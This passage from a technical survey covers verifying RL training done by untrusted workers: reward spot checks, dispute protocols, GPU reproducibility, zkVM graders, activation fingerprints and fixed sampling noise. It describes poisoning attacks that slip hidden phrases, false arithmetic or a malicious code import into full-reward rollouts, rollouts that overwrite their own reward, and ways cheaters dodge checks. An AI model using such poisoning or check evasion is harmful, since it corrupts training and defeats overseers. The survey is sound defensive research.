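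Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a covert adversary, meaning a party that will cheat unless it is likely to be caught. Spot checks work well against such a party, but less well against an intruder who needs only a few false rewards. If 100 false rewards in a run of a million were enough to plant a hidden behaviour, 3,000 spot checks would have only a 26% chance of finding one. When grading takes little compute, the auditor can check every reward. At a thousandth of a second per answer, a million answers take about 17 minutes.

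As with grader inputs, the prover must publish the Merkle root before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise the prover could compute the selected rewards honestly and invent the rest. The prover must also be unable to influence the sample.

The random numbers that select the sample should come from the auditor, or from a public source that releases them after the prover has committed to the root. Deriving the sample from the root would save a message, but the prover could then change an irrelevant detail in one record, compute the new root and see whether the new sample misses the false rewards. With 1% false rewards and 300 checks, about one root in twenty produces a sample that misses them all, so the prover needs about twenty attempts. If the prover refuses to open a selected record, the auditor should count this as a failed check, since a cheating prover would withhold the false ones.

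### How large a penalty has to be

Whether detection deters anyone depends on what a cheat loses. Suppose a worker submits *N* rewards and gains *g* from each false one, perhaps by saving the cost of the computation. If any of the auditor's *k* checks fails, the worker loses *L*, which includes withheld pay as well as any fine. A worker who falsifies a share *f* expects to gain *fNg* and to lose *L* times the detection probability. Cheating is unprofitable on average if:

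> L > fNg / [1 − (1 − f)ᵏ]

When *f* is very small, the detection probability is close to *kf*, and the condition becomes *L* > *Ng*/*k*. The required loss rises with *f*, because the gain keeps rising while the detection probability cannot exceed 1. If the worker falsifies everything, the loss must exceed *Ng*, the gain from the whole batch, and a loss that large is enough whatever share the worker falsifies.

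With 10,000 rewards and a gain of a tenth of a cent from falsifying each one, that loss is just over $10. A worker who falsifies 1% of the rewards gains 10 cents and, with 300 checks, has a 95% chance of losing the $10. At this penalty, even one check per batch would make cheating unprofitable on average, though most small frauds would go unnoticed.

This calculation assumes that the gain grows with the number of false rewards. But the intruder with 100 false rewards in a million wants one particular result. With a 26% chance of detection, the loss if caught would have to be nearly four times the value of that result to outweigh it. The calculation also assumes that the auditor can collect the penalty. An anonymous worker can disappear, so the coordinator would need a deposit in advance.

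A heavy penalty is fair only if honest workers never fail a check. If honest machines disagree on 0.1% of rewards, checking 300 rewards per batch would wrongly fail 26% of honest batches, and checking more would fail a larger share.

### Settling a dispute

After a failed check, the worker and the auditor have different results, and each can blame the other. A neutral referee can settle the matter for a small grading program by running it. This isn't practical if the computation is a large reward model or a long stretch of training and the referee has only a laptop. A dispute protocol lets the referee rerun a tiny part of the computation instead:

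1. Both parties run the declared computation from the same starting point. They commit to the intermediate states by hashing them.
2. The referee compares the final hashes. If they match, there is no dispute.
3. If they differ, the referee compares the hashes from halfway through. A match there means that the parties diverged later, and a mismatch means that they diverged earlier.
4. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch until only one step remains. The parties agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
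5. The referee runs that step and sees whose result is right.

This takes about 20 comparisons for a computation of a million steps. The parties have committed to their states, so neither can change its account after learning which step the referee is checking.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh applied this idea to training in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), building on a blockchain protocol. In their version, a client who suspects the company that trained its model asks an auditor to repeat the training. The trainer and the auditor each put hashes of the model's weights in a Merkle tree, and the trees are compared to find the first difference. A judge who can run only a small part of the training, such as one pass through the data, can then penalise the trainer for cheating or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer who doesn't reply in time fails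 the audit.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) reduced the referee's work further. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that wants to combine many untrusted GPUs into a computing service. Their protocol starts by finding the first training step on which the parties differ. Saving and hashing a large model after every step would be slow (about 15 seconds each time for an 8-billion-parameter model on their test machine), so the parties save only occasional checkpoints. If there is a dispute, they rerun the stretch in question and save checkpoints more often. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the parties repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100, this falls below 1.1%, but the checkpoints take up a few terabytes.

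Verde then locates the disagreement within the disputed step. A neural network is a sequence of operators, such as matrix multiplications, and each party hashes the inputs and outputs of every one. The referee finds the first operator for which the two records differ. If the parties list different operators, the referee checks them against the declared model. If they list different inputs, the referee traces the input back to an operator on which they agreed, or to the starting checkpoint. The referee has to compute something only if the inputs match and the outputs differ, and then it reruns just that operator. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

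For a disputed reward-model score, the list of rewards already identifies the disputed item, so the parties could go straight to comparing operators. The correct result is guaranteed to win if at least one party is honest. If every party is dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result, and if they all report the same wrong result, no dispute begins. Having two of a developer's own subsidiaries check each other therefore adds no assurance.

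### Why honest GPUs disagree

Dispute protocols treat any difference between two results as evidence that someone cheated. But two honest parties can easily get different results on GPUs, because computers store most numbers with limited digits and round after each operation.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. The order of addition changes the result even though every step is rounded correctly. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads, and different models of GPU divide it differently. Even on one GPU, the order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the software processes together. Tensor cores, the circuits that NVIDIA's GPUs use for matrix multiplication,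 also handle the last digits differently from one generation to the next.

Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the vendor's standard software. None of the seven gave identical results on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output values differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

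Such differences can grow. A language model chooses each word by comparing probabilities, so a tiny change can decide a near tie, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements showing that batch size, number of GPUs and type of GPU shifted a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Differences also accumulate in training. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three types of GPU, with the same software and random seed, and got accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%.

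GRPO can magnify an error in a reward model's score. Suppose that eight identical answers should all receive 0.7, but rounding raises one score by a millionth. GRPO divides that score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, and both are tiny, so the answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the single false reward produced in the earlier example. Some versions of GRPO prevent this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantage is less than 0.01.

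An auditor could ignore small differences, as with the activation fingerprints in the next section. But Cankaya argues that any tolerance lets a dishonest prover hide something. With reward scores, a prover could shift each score in the direction it prefers while staying just within the limit.

### Making the results match exactly

One remedy is to fix the order of operations on every machine. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that performs each sum in the same order on any GPU that follows the common standard for 32-bit arithmetic. This leaves some of the GPU's parallel capacity unused. They measured the following extra running time compared with ordinary software:

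| Model and GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

At least two parties have to do the computation, so the total computing time for a disputed or duplicated job is at least twice these running times. RepOps also works only on one GPU at a time and in 32-bit arithmetic, but developers train large models on many GPUs and mostly at lower precision.

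Later work has made it faster to run models reproducibly. ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, stores weights in 16 bits and computes in 32 bits, in a fixed order. It gave identical results for all seven multiplications tested on all three GPUs. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the leading earlier method, which usually produces matching text but doesn't guarantee it. ReproFuse guarantees identical results only for the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic.

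Another group of methods makes results independent of the batch size on a single type of GPU. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the best-known version, by the company Thinking Machines Lab, reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the same company's baseline implementation produced identical output in 1,000 runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. It also says that the company helped extend the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims that its V4 model's reproducible software adds very little overhead. If that holds elsewhere, choosing a reproducible system would no longer mean giving up much performance.

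Srivastava and colleagues allow the GPUs to produce different results and correct the differences afterwards. The trainer and the auditor both compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most differences. Occasionally a value falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a midpoint, and the auditor rounds the same way when necessary.

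The method gave identical models across three types of GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. In each step, the auditor had to correct at most about 20 to 25 values, but the trainer had to record millions because nobody could predict which ones would need correcting. For GPT-2, the compressed record took 18 to 20 megabytes per step. The GPT-2 tested had 117 million parameters, not the 1.5 billion that Arun and colleagues state when comparing the two methods. A much larger model might therefore need far more storage.

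The rounding record also gives the trainer a little freedom. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor uses could find the values near a midpoint, try rounding each one up and down, and keep the resulting model they like best. Srivastava and colleagues think this freedom is too limited for the trainer to plant a chosen backdoor, but leave a full analysis to future work.

Cankaya found that special software is often unnecessary if the prover keeps good records. In his tests, popular programs for running language models gave identical results when he fixed the type of GPU, the exact weights, the division of work between GPUs, the software versions and the batch size. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Most of these conditions stay the same throughout a job, so the main addition to the records is one number per batch. He also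 built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduces how several NVIDIA GPUs round numbers, so the auditor doesn't need the prover's hardware.

In these tests, the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, so a company that sells reward-model scores could reveal the batch size without revealing its other customers' texts. However, Cankaya only tested running models, not training them. Training uses further operations that often add numbers in an unpredictable order, although alternatives with a fixed order exist.

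### Proving that a grading program ran

All these methods require someone to rerun the grader, so that person has to see the grader and its inputs. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, avoids this by producing a short proof that a particular program gave a particular output.

*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) explains how a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) works. The developer writes the program in an ordinary language, usually Rust, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a simple processor. The zkVM runs these instructions and records each one, along with every use of memory. A prover turns the record into a proof. The verifier checks the proof against the program's public inputs and outputs and an identifier of the compiled program, without running the program. A grader run in a zkVM could take the rollout and the answer key as private inputs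 and reveal only the reward and the commitments to those inputs.

The compute needed for a proof depends mainly on how many instructions, or cycles, the program executes. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* claims that the company's zkVM, Jolt, can prove over 10 million cycles per second on a MacBook. For larger machines, the best figures come from blockchains. Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*, reports that a preview version of OpenVM proved blocks of Ethereum transactions in an average of 5.0 seconds on four RTX 5090 cards, though he advises against using it in production. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* gives a figure of about 600 million cycles per block, which would put OpenVM's speed at about 120 million cycles per second. This conversion is rough because the 600 million figure is for a different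 zkVM and an earlier period. The speed measurements are also the developers' own.

In an older comparison by ZKsync on a single H100 GPU, speeds ranged from 1.1 million cycles per second for RISC Zero to 21.8 million for ZKsync's own Airbender. Speed also varies with the type of instruction. When Oshitani tested the zkVM SP1 on four RTX 4090 cards in *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, proving a cycle took between about 63 and 930 nanoseconds.

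The following estimates for graders use 10 million cycles per second for the laptop and 120 million for the four cards. They assume that a normal processor executes 3 billion instructions per second and that the four cards together cost $2 an hour to rent.

| Grader | Cycles | Laptop | Four GPUs | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small compiled answer checker | 3.4 million | 0.3 seconds | 0.03 seconds | under $0.0001 |
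| Answer checker in Python that takes 0.5 seconds | 1.5 billion | 2.5 minutes | 13 seconds | $0.01 |
| Test suite that takes 2 seconds | 6 billion | 10 minutes | 50 seconds | $0.03 |
| Program that loops until a 10-second limit | 30 billion | 50 minutes | 4 minutes | $0.14 |

Hashing takes up most of the small checker's cycles. Parsing and comparing the answer might take a million cycles, but hashing a 40,000-character rollout takes about 2.4 million more, at 60 cycles per character. Without the hash, the proof would not be tied to that rollout. Some zkVMs have special circuits that reduce the computation needed for hashing. A Python checker may spend most of its time starting the interpreter and loading an algebra library, so rewriting it in Rust would make it much faster. For test suites, the rollouts that take the most computation to prove are those that fail because their code never stops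 running.

Proving may take much longer in practice. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a student project at MIT, ran a Lean proof checker inside SP1. Lean itself took 2.6 milliseconds to check a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. By the assumptions above, that is about 8 million cycles, which should take less than a second to prove on the laptop, but the project's zkVM proof took 120 seconds to generate. The checker, the zkVM and the hardware all differed from those in the estimate, so the gap has no single explanation, but it is a reason not to rely on headline speeds. Verifying the zkVM's proof took 135 milliseconds, about fifty times as long as checking the Lean proof directly, so for small graders like this one, a zkVM is worth using only if something has to stay secret.

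A zkVM makes it harder to run code that the policy model wrote. On an ordinary computer, the operating system keeps the tested program out of the grader's memory. A zkVM has no operating system, so a rollout could contain a program that overwrites its own reward, and the proof would still be valid because the computation did happen that way. The grader would need to run the code in an interpreter that confines it, which adds cycles. Some zkVMs, including SP1, also lack floating-point instructions, so the grader has to emulate them in software or compare answers as exact fractions.

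A valid proof can also come from a faulty program. Wang and colleagues recall that Google used a zkVM to support a claim about a quantum algorithm without revealing the algorithm. The security company Trail of Bits then exploited bugs in Google's program to produce a valid proof of the false claim that it knew a better one.

Tan and colleagues studied a subtler version of this problem, in which the source code is right but the compiler translates it wrongly. They collected 88 known compiler bugs, 48 of which could make a program in SP1 output a wrong result. Existing programs rarely triggered these bugs. But when the researchers asked an AI agent to write harmless-looking changes that would trigger one, it succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, for about $40 per project, and four of its changes led to wrong outputs. An engineer could corrupt a grader this way, and neither a review of the source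 code nor the proof would expose it. Rerunning a sample of rewards with a different compiler might expose the bug, if the sample included an answer that triggered it.

### When the tests are private

Developers have good reason to keep test cases private, because later models may train on public tests and learn the expected outputs instead of how to solve the problem. While the tests stay private, only an auditor whom the developer trusts with them can recompute the reward in the ordinary way.

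With a zkVM, the developer can commit to the tests before training. The grader takes the tests as a private input, checks that they match the commitment, runs the rollout's code and outputs the reward. Anyone can then confirm that the developer used the same tests for every rollout of a given prompt. As with any secret grader, a chosen auditor still has to inspect the tests, because outsiders can't distinguish a commitment to real tests from a commitment to an empty test suite, which every program passes.

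The proof itself may also reveal the tests. Catenaa's *A16z Crypto Updates Jolt zkVM, Questions ZK Label* (2026) reports a16z crypto's complaint that many products sold as zkVMs don't hide their inputs unless the developer wraps the proof in a second one. In the Lean experiment, wrapping raised the time for the addition proof from 120 to 957 seconds. The extra time was similar for all three theorems Wang and colleagues tried, because the second proof covers a task of fixed size. A developer could therefore grade many rollouts in one program and wrap the proof only once.

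Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals the reward, so anyone who can submit programs for grading can learn what the tests check by changing one detail at a time and seeing which versions pass. The developer can limit this by restricting who submits programs.

If the tests need to stay secret only during training, the developer can avoid zkVMs by committing to the tests at the start and publishing them at the end. Anyone can then rerun the grader on the published rollouts, which takes only the compute needed to run the tests. However, the developer has to write new tests for the next model, and outsiders can't check the rewards until the run is over.

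## Checking that the scored answer came from the stated model

Rerunning a grader can confirm that an answer received the correct reward, but not which model produced it. A worker might submit text generated by a smaller model, generated by an old version of the policy model, or written by hand. Training would then reinforce text that the current policy model did not generate, even if every reward was correct.

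### Poisoned answers that earn full reward

In the attacks that Blagoev and colleagues tested, all the rewards are calculated honestly. Four owners each train a copy of a language model and share the answers their copies write. Each owner grades all the answers by the same rule and uses them to update its own copy. One owner is malicious and supplies 25% of the answers. The grader checks only the final answer or the program's output, so the attacker's answers earn full reward even though they contain extra content hidden in the rest of the text.

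The honest models learned the additions along with the solutions, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the figures are averages over five runs of 100 steps.

| What the attacker added | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase at the start of the reasoning | Almost all answers contained it within 40 steps |
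| The claim that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 makes 5 | Success rate levelled off at about 90% |
| A line that loads the attacker's code library | Success rate of over 50% |
| Needlessly long but correct reasoning | Answers more than doubled in length |

The code library could be harmless during training and turn malicious once the model is in use. Models with 3 billion parameters also learned the unwanted behaviour, though most of the attacks took longer to work.

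A few poisoned answers are enough. Suppose that a share *p* of the answers in a group are poisoned and get a reward of 1, while all the others get 0. Each poisoned answer then has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). Multiplying by *p* gives their combined effect on the group:

> combined effect = √(p(1 − p))

This value is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are poisoned. It is still 0.4 when one in five is poisoned, and 0.28 when one in twelve is. An attacker who writes all the answers to a prompt should therefore poison half of them and fill the rest with gibberish. Honest participants' correct answers to the same prompts compete with the poisoned ones, and the attack failed when the attacker's share was very low.

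Hiding the answer key from the participants did not help. The attackers generated several solutions to each problem, took the most common result as the right one, and did as well as before.

### Two filters and what got past them

Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. In the one that requires less computation, each honest participant runs the incoming text through its own copy of the model and rejects an answer if any token was not among the 50 most likely at that point. This kept out the irrelevant phrase and the code library but not the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also had no effect on the overlong answers. The attacker had obtained those by asking the trained model for 80 answers to each question and submitting the longest one that earned full reward, so every token came from the right model.

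The other defence uses a 14-billion-parameter model as a judge, which reads each answer and sets its reward to zero if it finds anything false or irrelevant. The judge stopped the phrase and the library from spreading. The false arithmetic spread until about step 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. The overlong answers again passed, because nothing in them was wrong.

The judge also rejected about a quarter of the correct reference solutions that came with the dataset. When it decided without first writing out its reasoning, it accepted 95% of those solutions, but also 86% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase.

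Blagoev and colleagues conclude that their defences prevent everything except the overlong answers, for which they recommend a length limit. This slightly overstates their success, since neither defence kept the false arithmetic out from the start. Their attackers also did not try to evade the defences, for example by including text that manipulates the judge.

They suggest a stronger check that they did not build. If all participants use reproducible operators and publish the seed for each answer, anyone with the same model can regenerate the answer exactly. An attacker who could not choose the seed could then no longer pick the longest of 80 answers.

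### Fingerprinting the model's activations

A validator can also look inside the model. As a neural network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and a different model produces different numbers from the same text. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, turn these numbers into a compact fingerprint. Most of them work at Prime Intellect, a company that organises AI training on computers with many different owners. Their method has five steps:

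1. While the model writes, the worker records the activations of its last layer. For every 32 new tokens, it keeps the 128 largest values and their positions.
2. The worker encodes these positions and values as a polynomial and sends its coefficients with the answer.
3. The validator runs the finished text through the declared model and finds its own 128 largest values.
4. For each of these, the validator puts the position into the worker's polynomial, which should return nearly the same value.
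5. The validator counts the differences and accepts the answer if they stay within set limits.

The worker keeps the largest values because rounding affects them least. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, whose last layer produces 4,096 values per token, the worker's and validator's values had the same exponent 99.5% of the time among the 128 largest. Among all 4,096 values, the figure was 91.5%. (Computers store a number in two parts, an exponent for its scale and a mantissa for its digits.)

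The polynomial saves space because the worker doesn't have to send the positions of the values. Suppose the worker keeps only two values, 4 at position 3 and 8 at position 5. The line *y* = 2*x* − 2 passes through both points, so the worker can send just the coefficients 2 and −2. A validator who evaluates the line at positions 3 and 5 gets 4 and 8. If the validator ran a different model and found its largest value at position 9, the line would give 16, which is unrelated to the value that model produced there.

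With 128 points, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. TOPLOC calculates with whole numbers and remainders, which avoids further rounding. The proof also includes the divisor, which adds two bytes, for a total of 258 bytes per 32 tokens. A rollout of 10,000 tokens needs about 81 kilobytes, whereas storing all the last layer's activations for the 8-billion-parameter model would take 82 megabytes.

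Checking an answer is much faster than generating it, because the validator already has the whole text and can process it in a single pass. During generation, the model produces one token at a time and has to load its weights from the GPU's memory for each one. Ong and colleagues validated an answer from a 13-billion-parameter model in 81 milliseconds.

### What the limits tolerate

For models that run in 16-bit precision, the validator rejects a proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it also compares the mantissas, which range from 0 to 127, and rejects the proof if their mean difference exceeds 10 or their median difference exceeds 8. A mean difference of 10 means the values are about 4% to 8% apart, so the limits easily allow for honest rounding differences.

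| Test | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different GPUs | At most 20 |
| Same model, different software for the attention layers | At most 28 |
| Limit | 38 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

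TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at some of the same measurements, so this is weaker evidence than a test on fresh data. It also distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit computation, as long as the validator used 32 bits. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was small, and the validator might need to use the same hardware and attention software as the worker to detect the difference reliably.

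For comparison, Ong and colleagues list SVIP, a method from 2024, with error rates of about 3% for accepting a cheat and about 4% for rejecting honest work. SVIP checks an answer in 5.6 milliseconds, but a trusted party has to train an extra detection model for every language model the method covers.

### Text that the model did not choose

A valid TOPLOC proof shows that the declared model produces the activations encoded in the proof when it processes the submitted text, but not that the model chose the text. A worker can have a smaller model write the answer, run the finished answer through the declared model once, and build a valid proof from the resulting activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap as a limit on detecting speculative decoding (in which a small model drafts text for a larger one). The method should also work for text that a person wrote, so Blagoev and colleagues'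 attacker could have attached valid proofs to all four kinds of poisoned answer.

TOPLOC may also accept a model that differs only slightly from the declared one. Ong and colleagues expect small changes to a prompt, or slight updates to a model's weights, to be much harder to detect than the substitutions they tested. In reinforcement learning, consecutive versions of the policy model differ by such slight updates. TOPLOC can therefore show that a rollout came from a model very close to the policy model, but probably not which version generated it.

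A customer could also abuse the check. Some prompts may make rounding errors grow unusually fast, and a customer who searches for them could cause an honest worker to fail it.

### INTELLECT-2: a large run with untrusted workers

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in reinforcement learning. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics and programming problems. It ran the training cluster and the validators itself, and outsiders generated the rollouts on their own machines. Generating the rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training. Each round used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems.

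The validators added several checks to TOPLOC, each aimed at a particular way of cheating.

| What a worker might do | How the validators checked |
|---|---|
| Use another model or a compressed copy | TOPLOC proof |
| Let a smaller model choose the words | Probabilities that the declared model gives to those words |
| Stop early to save computation | The answer must reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gives a probability above 10% |
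| Pick easy problems | A seed assigns the problems |
| Report absurd numbers | Rewards and advantages must lie within set bounds |

The check on word choice partly closes the gap that TOPLOC leaves. A model gives a high probability to most of the words it picks itself. If a smaller model picks the words, the larger model gives many of them probabilities near zero, which form a second cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues give no error rates for this check.

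The seed for choosing problems is the worker's network address multiplied by the step number, plus the number of files the worker has already submitted for that step. Anyone can recompute the seed, so a worker can't claim to have drawn an easier problem. But a person who registers many addresses would still get many draws. No seed determines the words of an answer, so a worker could also generate many answers to its assigned problem and submit the ones it prefers.

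If a submission failed a check, the system removed the worker from the pool and "slashed" it, a blockchain term for a financial penalty. The validators checked only a random part of the submissions and usually finished within a minute. Collecting enough rollouts for a batch took 22 to 29 minutes, so validation caused little delay. Producing the proofs slowed the workers by about 1%.

The rewards had weaker protection. Workers ran the model's programs against the tests on their own machines and reported rewards and advantages with their rollouts. The validators checked that these numbers were within the bounds, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't describe anyone recomputing them. A false 1 in place of a 0 would pass any sensible bounds check. For the mathematics problems, the company could have fixed this by regrading every answer, which would take only a few seconds per round.

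INTELLECT-2's reward rule would have discouraged the overlong-answer attack. Each prompt set a target number of thinking tokens, and the rule deducted 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below it, so an answer that ran 1,000 tokens over would lose 0.3. But the deduction only helps if someone other than the attacker calculates it.

### SYNTHETIC-2 and INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes a later version of TOPLOC for models too large for one machine. The project used over 1,250 GPUs to produce a dataset of four million answers, but did not train a model by reinforcement learning. For the largest model, several machines formed a chain in which each ran some of the layers and passed its activations to the next.

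The validator first checks the last machine's output. If it passes, the validator accepts the work of the whole chain. If it fails, the validator replays the computation one machine at a time until it finds the first faulty result, and the system penalises only that machine's owner. Without this replay, every honest worker in the chain could lose its pay because of one cheat.

Prime Intellect reports that checking typically took 1/25 of the compute needed to redo the work. It also reports a false-positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties in four million answers. The test was far larger than the original experiments. However, the company doesn't explain how it knew that those 37 workers were honest, and it doesn't estimate how many cheats it missed.

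The company planned to use the new dataset in another globally distributed training run, but its next major model, INTELLECT-3, does not seem to have relied on untrusted workers. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that they ran both stages of training on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs over two months. In such a cluster, the company controls both the machines that generate the rollouts and those that train on them.

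Their system also makes it harder to check where a rollout came from. To avoid waiting for long answers to finish, it loads new weights while the model is still generating, so several versions of the policy model can contribute to one rollout. A record of the rollout's origin would have to include which version generated each token.

### Fixing the random choices in advance

In *Gumbel Substitution*, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) directly address how tokens are chosen. They work on Reliquary, an open network that pays anyone who contributes rollouts. A coordinator grades every answer itself, so workers never report rewards. The coordinator also sets in advance the random numbers that workers must use to choose their tokens.

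A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, which determines the token's probability. A standard way to make a random choice is to add a separate random number, known as Gumbel noise, to each logit and take the token with the highest total:

> chosen token = the token v with the highest value of logit(v) + noise(v), where noise(v) = −ln(−ln U) and U is a random number between 0 and 1

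This method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Once the noise is fixed, the choice depends only on the model, so the trainer can add the same noise to its own logits and check whether it gets the same token.

Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and the noise is 0.20 for A and 0.90 for B. If we use the logarithms of the probabilities as logits and add the noise, A's total is −0.31 and B's is −0.02, so the model picks B. If rounding on another GPU changes the probabilities to 61% and 39%, B still wins. But if a heavily compressed copy of the model gives 70% and 30%, the totals become −0.16 and −0.30, so the copy picks A and the trainer would see a mismatch.

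One mismatch proves little, because honest machines also disagree when two totals are nearly equal. Fanucci and El Hassani therefore calculate a match rate, the share of tokens on which the worker and trainer agree, excluding tokens the model was at least 99% sure of. In their tests, the match rate was 98.5% to 99.4% for honest workers, 96.3% to 97.0% for a model with weights compressed to 8 bits, and about 85.5% for one compressed to 4 bits. The network rejects rollouts with a match rate below 90%.

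The match rate also gives an estimate of how far apart the two models are. If *d* is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one model's distribution into the other's, then for a worker who follows the protocol:

> d ≤ mismatch rate ≤ 2d / (1 + d)

A mismatch rate of 1.5% therefore corresponds to a *d* between about 0.8% and 1.5%.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues had already used shared randomness for verification in Token-DiFR (2025), which Fanucci and El Hassani cite as finding that an honest provider's tokens match a reference more than 98% of the time. The match rate depends on the sampling method. A common alternative to Gumbel noise uses one random number per token and lines up all the probabilities end to end, so tiny errors on thousands of unlikely tokens add up and shift the positions of the likely ones. In one comparison of honest machines, mismatches occurred 3.7%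 of the time with this method and 1.6% of the time with Gumbel noise.

If a worker compresses only the KV cache (the model's working memory of earlier text) to 8 bits, the match rate barely distinguishes its rollouts from honest ones. The match rate also doesn't reliably identify the policy version. In one test, rollouts from the latest weights matched 98.7% of the time, and rollouts from weights eight steps old still matched 94.9%.

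### Training on the trainer's own choice

Even an honest worker's model differs a little from the trainer's, because of rounding, compression or older weights. Over many steps, these differences can distort training. If *p* is the trainer's probability for a token, *q* the worker's and *R* the reward signal, the expected update at one position has two parts:

> expected update = E[R] × Σ q(v) ∇ln p(v) + Cov(R, ∇ln p(y))

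Here *y* is the token the worker chose, and ∇ln *p*(*v*) is the change in weights that makes token *v* more likely. The covariance is the useful part because it favours tokens that tend to come with higher rewards. The sum is zero when *q* equals *p*, because the trainer's probabilities always add up to 1, so none can rise unless others fall. When *q* differs from *p*, the sum pulls the model towards the worker's probabilities, whatever the rewards are.

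Earlier corrections require *q*, which on an open network would come from the worker. The worker could misreport it to give its own tokens more weight. Fanucci and El Hassani avoid this by changing which token the model learns from. At each position, the trainer works out which token its own model would have chosen with the same noise and trains on that one. The worker's text is used only as context. Because the trainer's choices follow *p* exactly, the pull towards the worker averages out to zero, even if nobody knows what hardware or weights the worker used.

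This guarantee covers only the part of the update that pulls towards the worker. The worker's model still determines which contexts come up. Where the two tokens differ, the trainer reinforces its own token using the reward for a rollout that contained the worker's token. No grader has scored a rollout with the trainer's token in it. Fanucci and El Hassani tested how much this matters by continuing the text from both tokens many times. The average difference in reward was 0.096, close to the 0.103 for ordinary positions with similar uncertainty, so the mismatches did not fall on especially important decisions. They ran this test only on mathematics.

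In practice, the pull is also not exactly zero. The trainer chooses tokens at a higher precision than it uses for the update, which leaves a discrepancy of about 0.5% of the probability. The network also discards the roughly 2.5% of rollouts that fail its checks, and these are not a random sample.

### Workers who try to beat the check

These checks leave a worker some room to deviate. In a rollout with 1,000 uncertain tokens, an honest worker might have about 14 mismatches, but the 90% limit allows 100. Another rule requires the total for each of the worker's tokens to be within 8 of the winning total, which rules out most very unlikely tokens. Fanucci and El Hassani don't claim that these limits catch every forger.

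They did not test the attacks of Blagoev and colleagues, but their method should make several of them harder. An irrelevant phrase would probably break the limit of 8. If it didn't, the trainer would replace the attacker's tokens with its own choices before training, though the attacker's text would remain as context. An attacker also couldn't generate 80 answers and submit the longest, because the noise allows only one answer per slot. The attacker could keep writing past the point where the noise produces a stop token, but the trainer would train on the stop token there. Fixed noise is therefore the most promising defence so far against overlong answers.

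The main weakness is that a worker receives the noise for the whole rollout at the start. It could look ahead and steer the text so that later random choices produce the output it wants, which breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. The coordinator could prevent this by revealing the noise one token at a time, but then workers could no longer generate answers independently. A worker can also discard a whole group of unwanted answers, though it then isn't paid for them.

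Some penalties come too late to protect the model. When a token looks suspicious, the coordinator replaces it with the trainer's choice and grades the answer again, but only after the weight update. Regrading changed the reward for 70 groups in the main run. The workers for those groups lost their pay, but the model had already trained on them.

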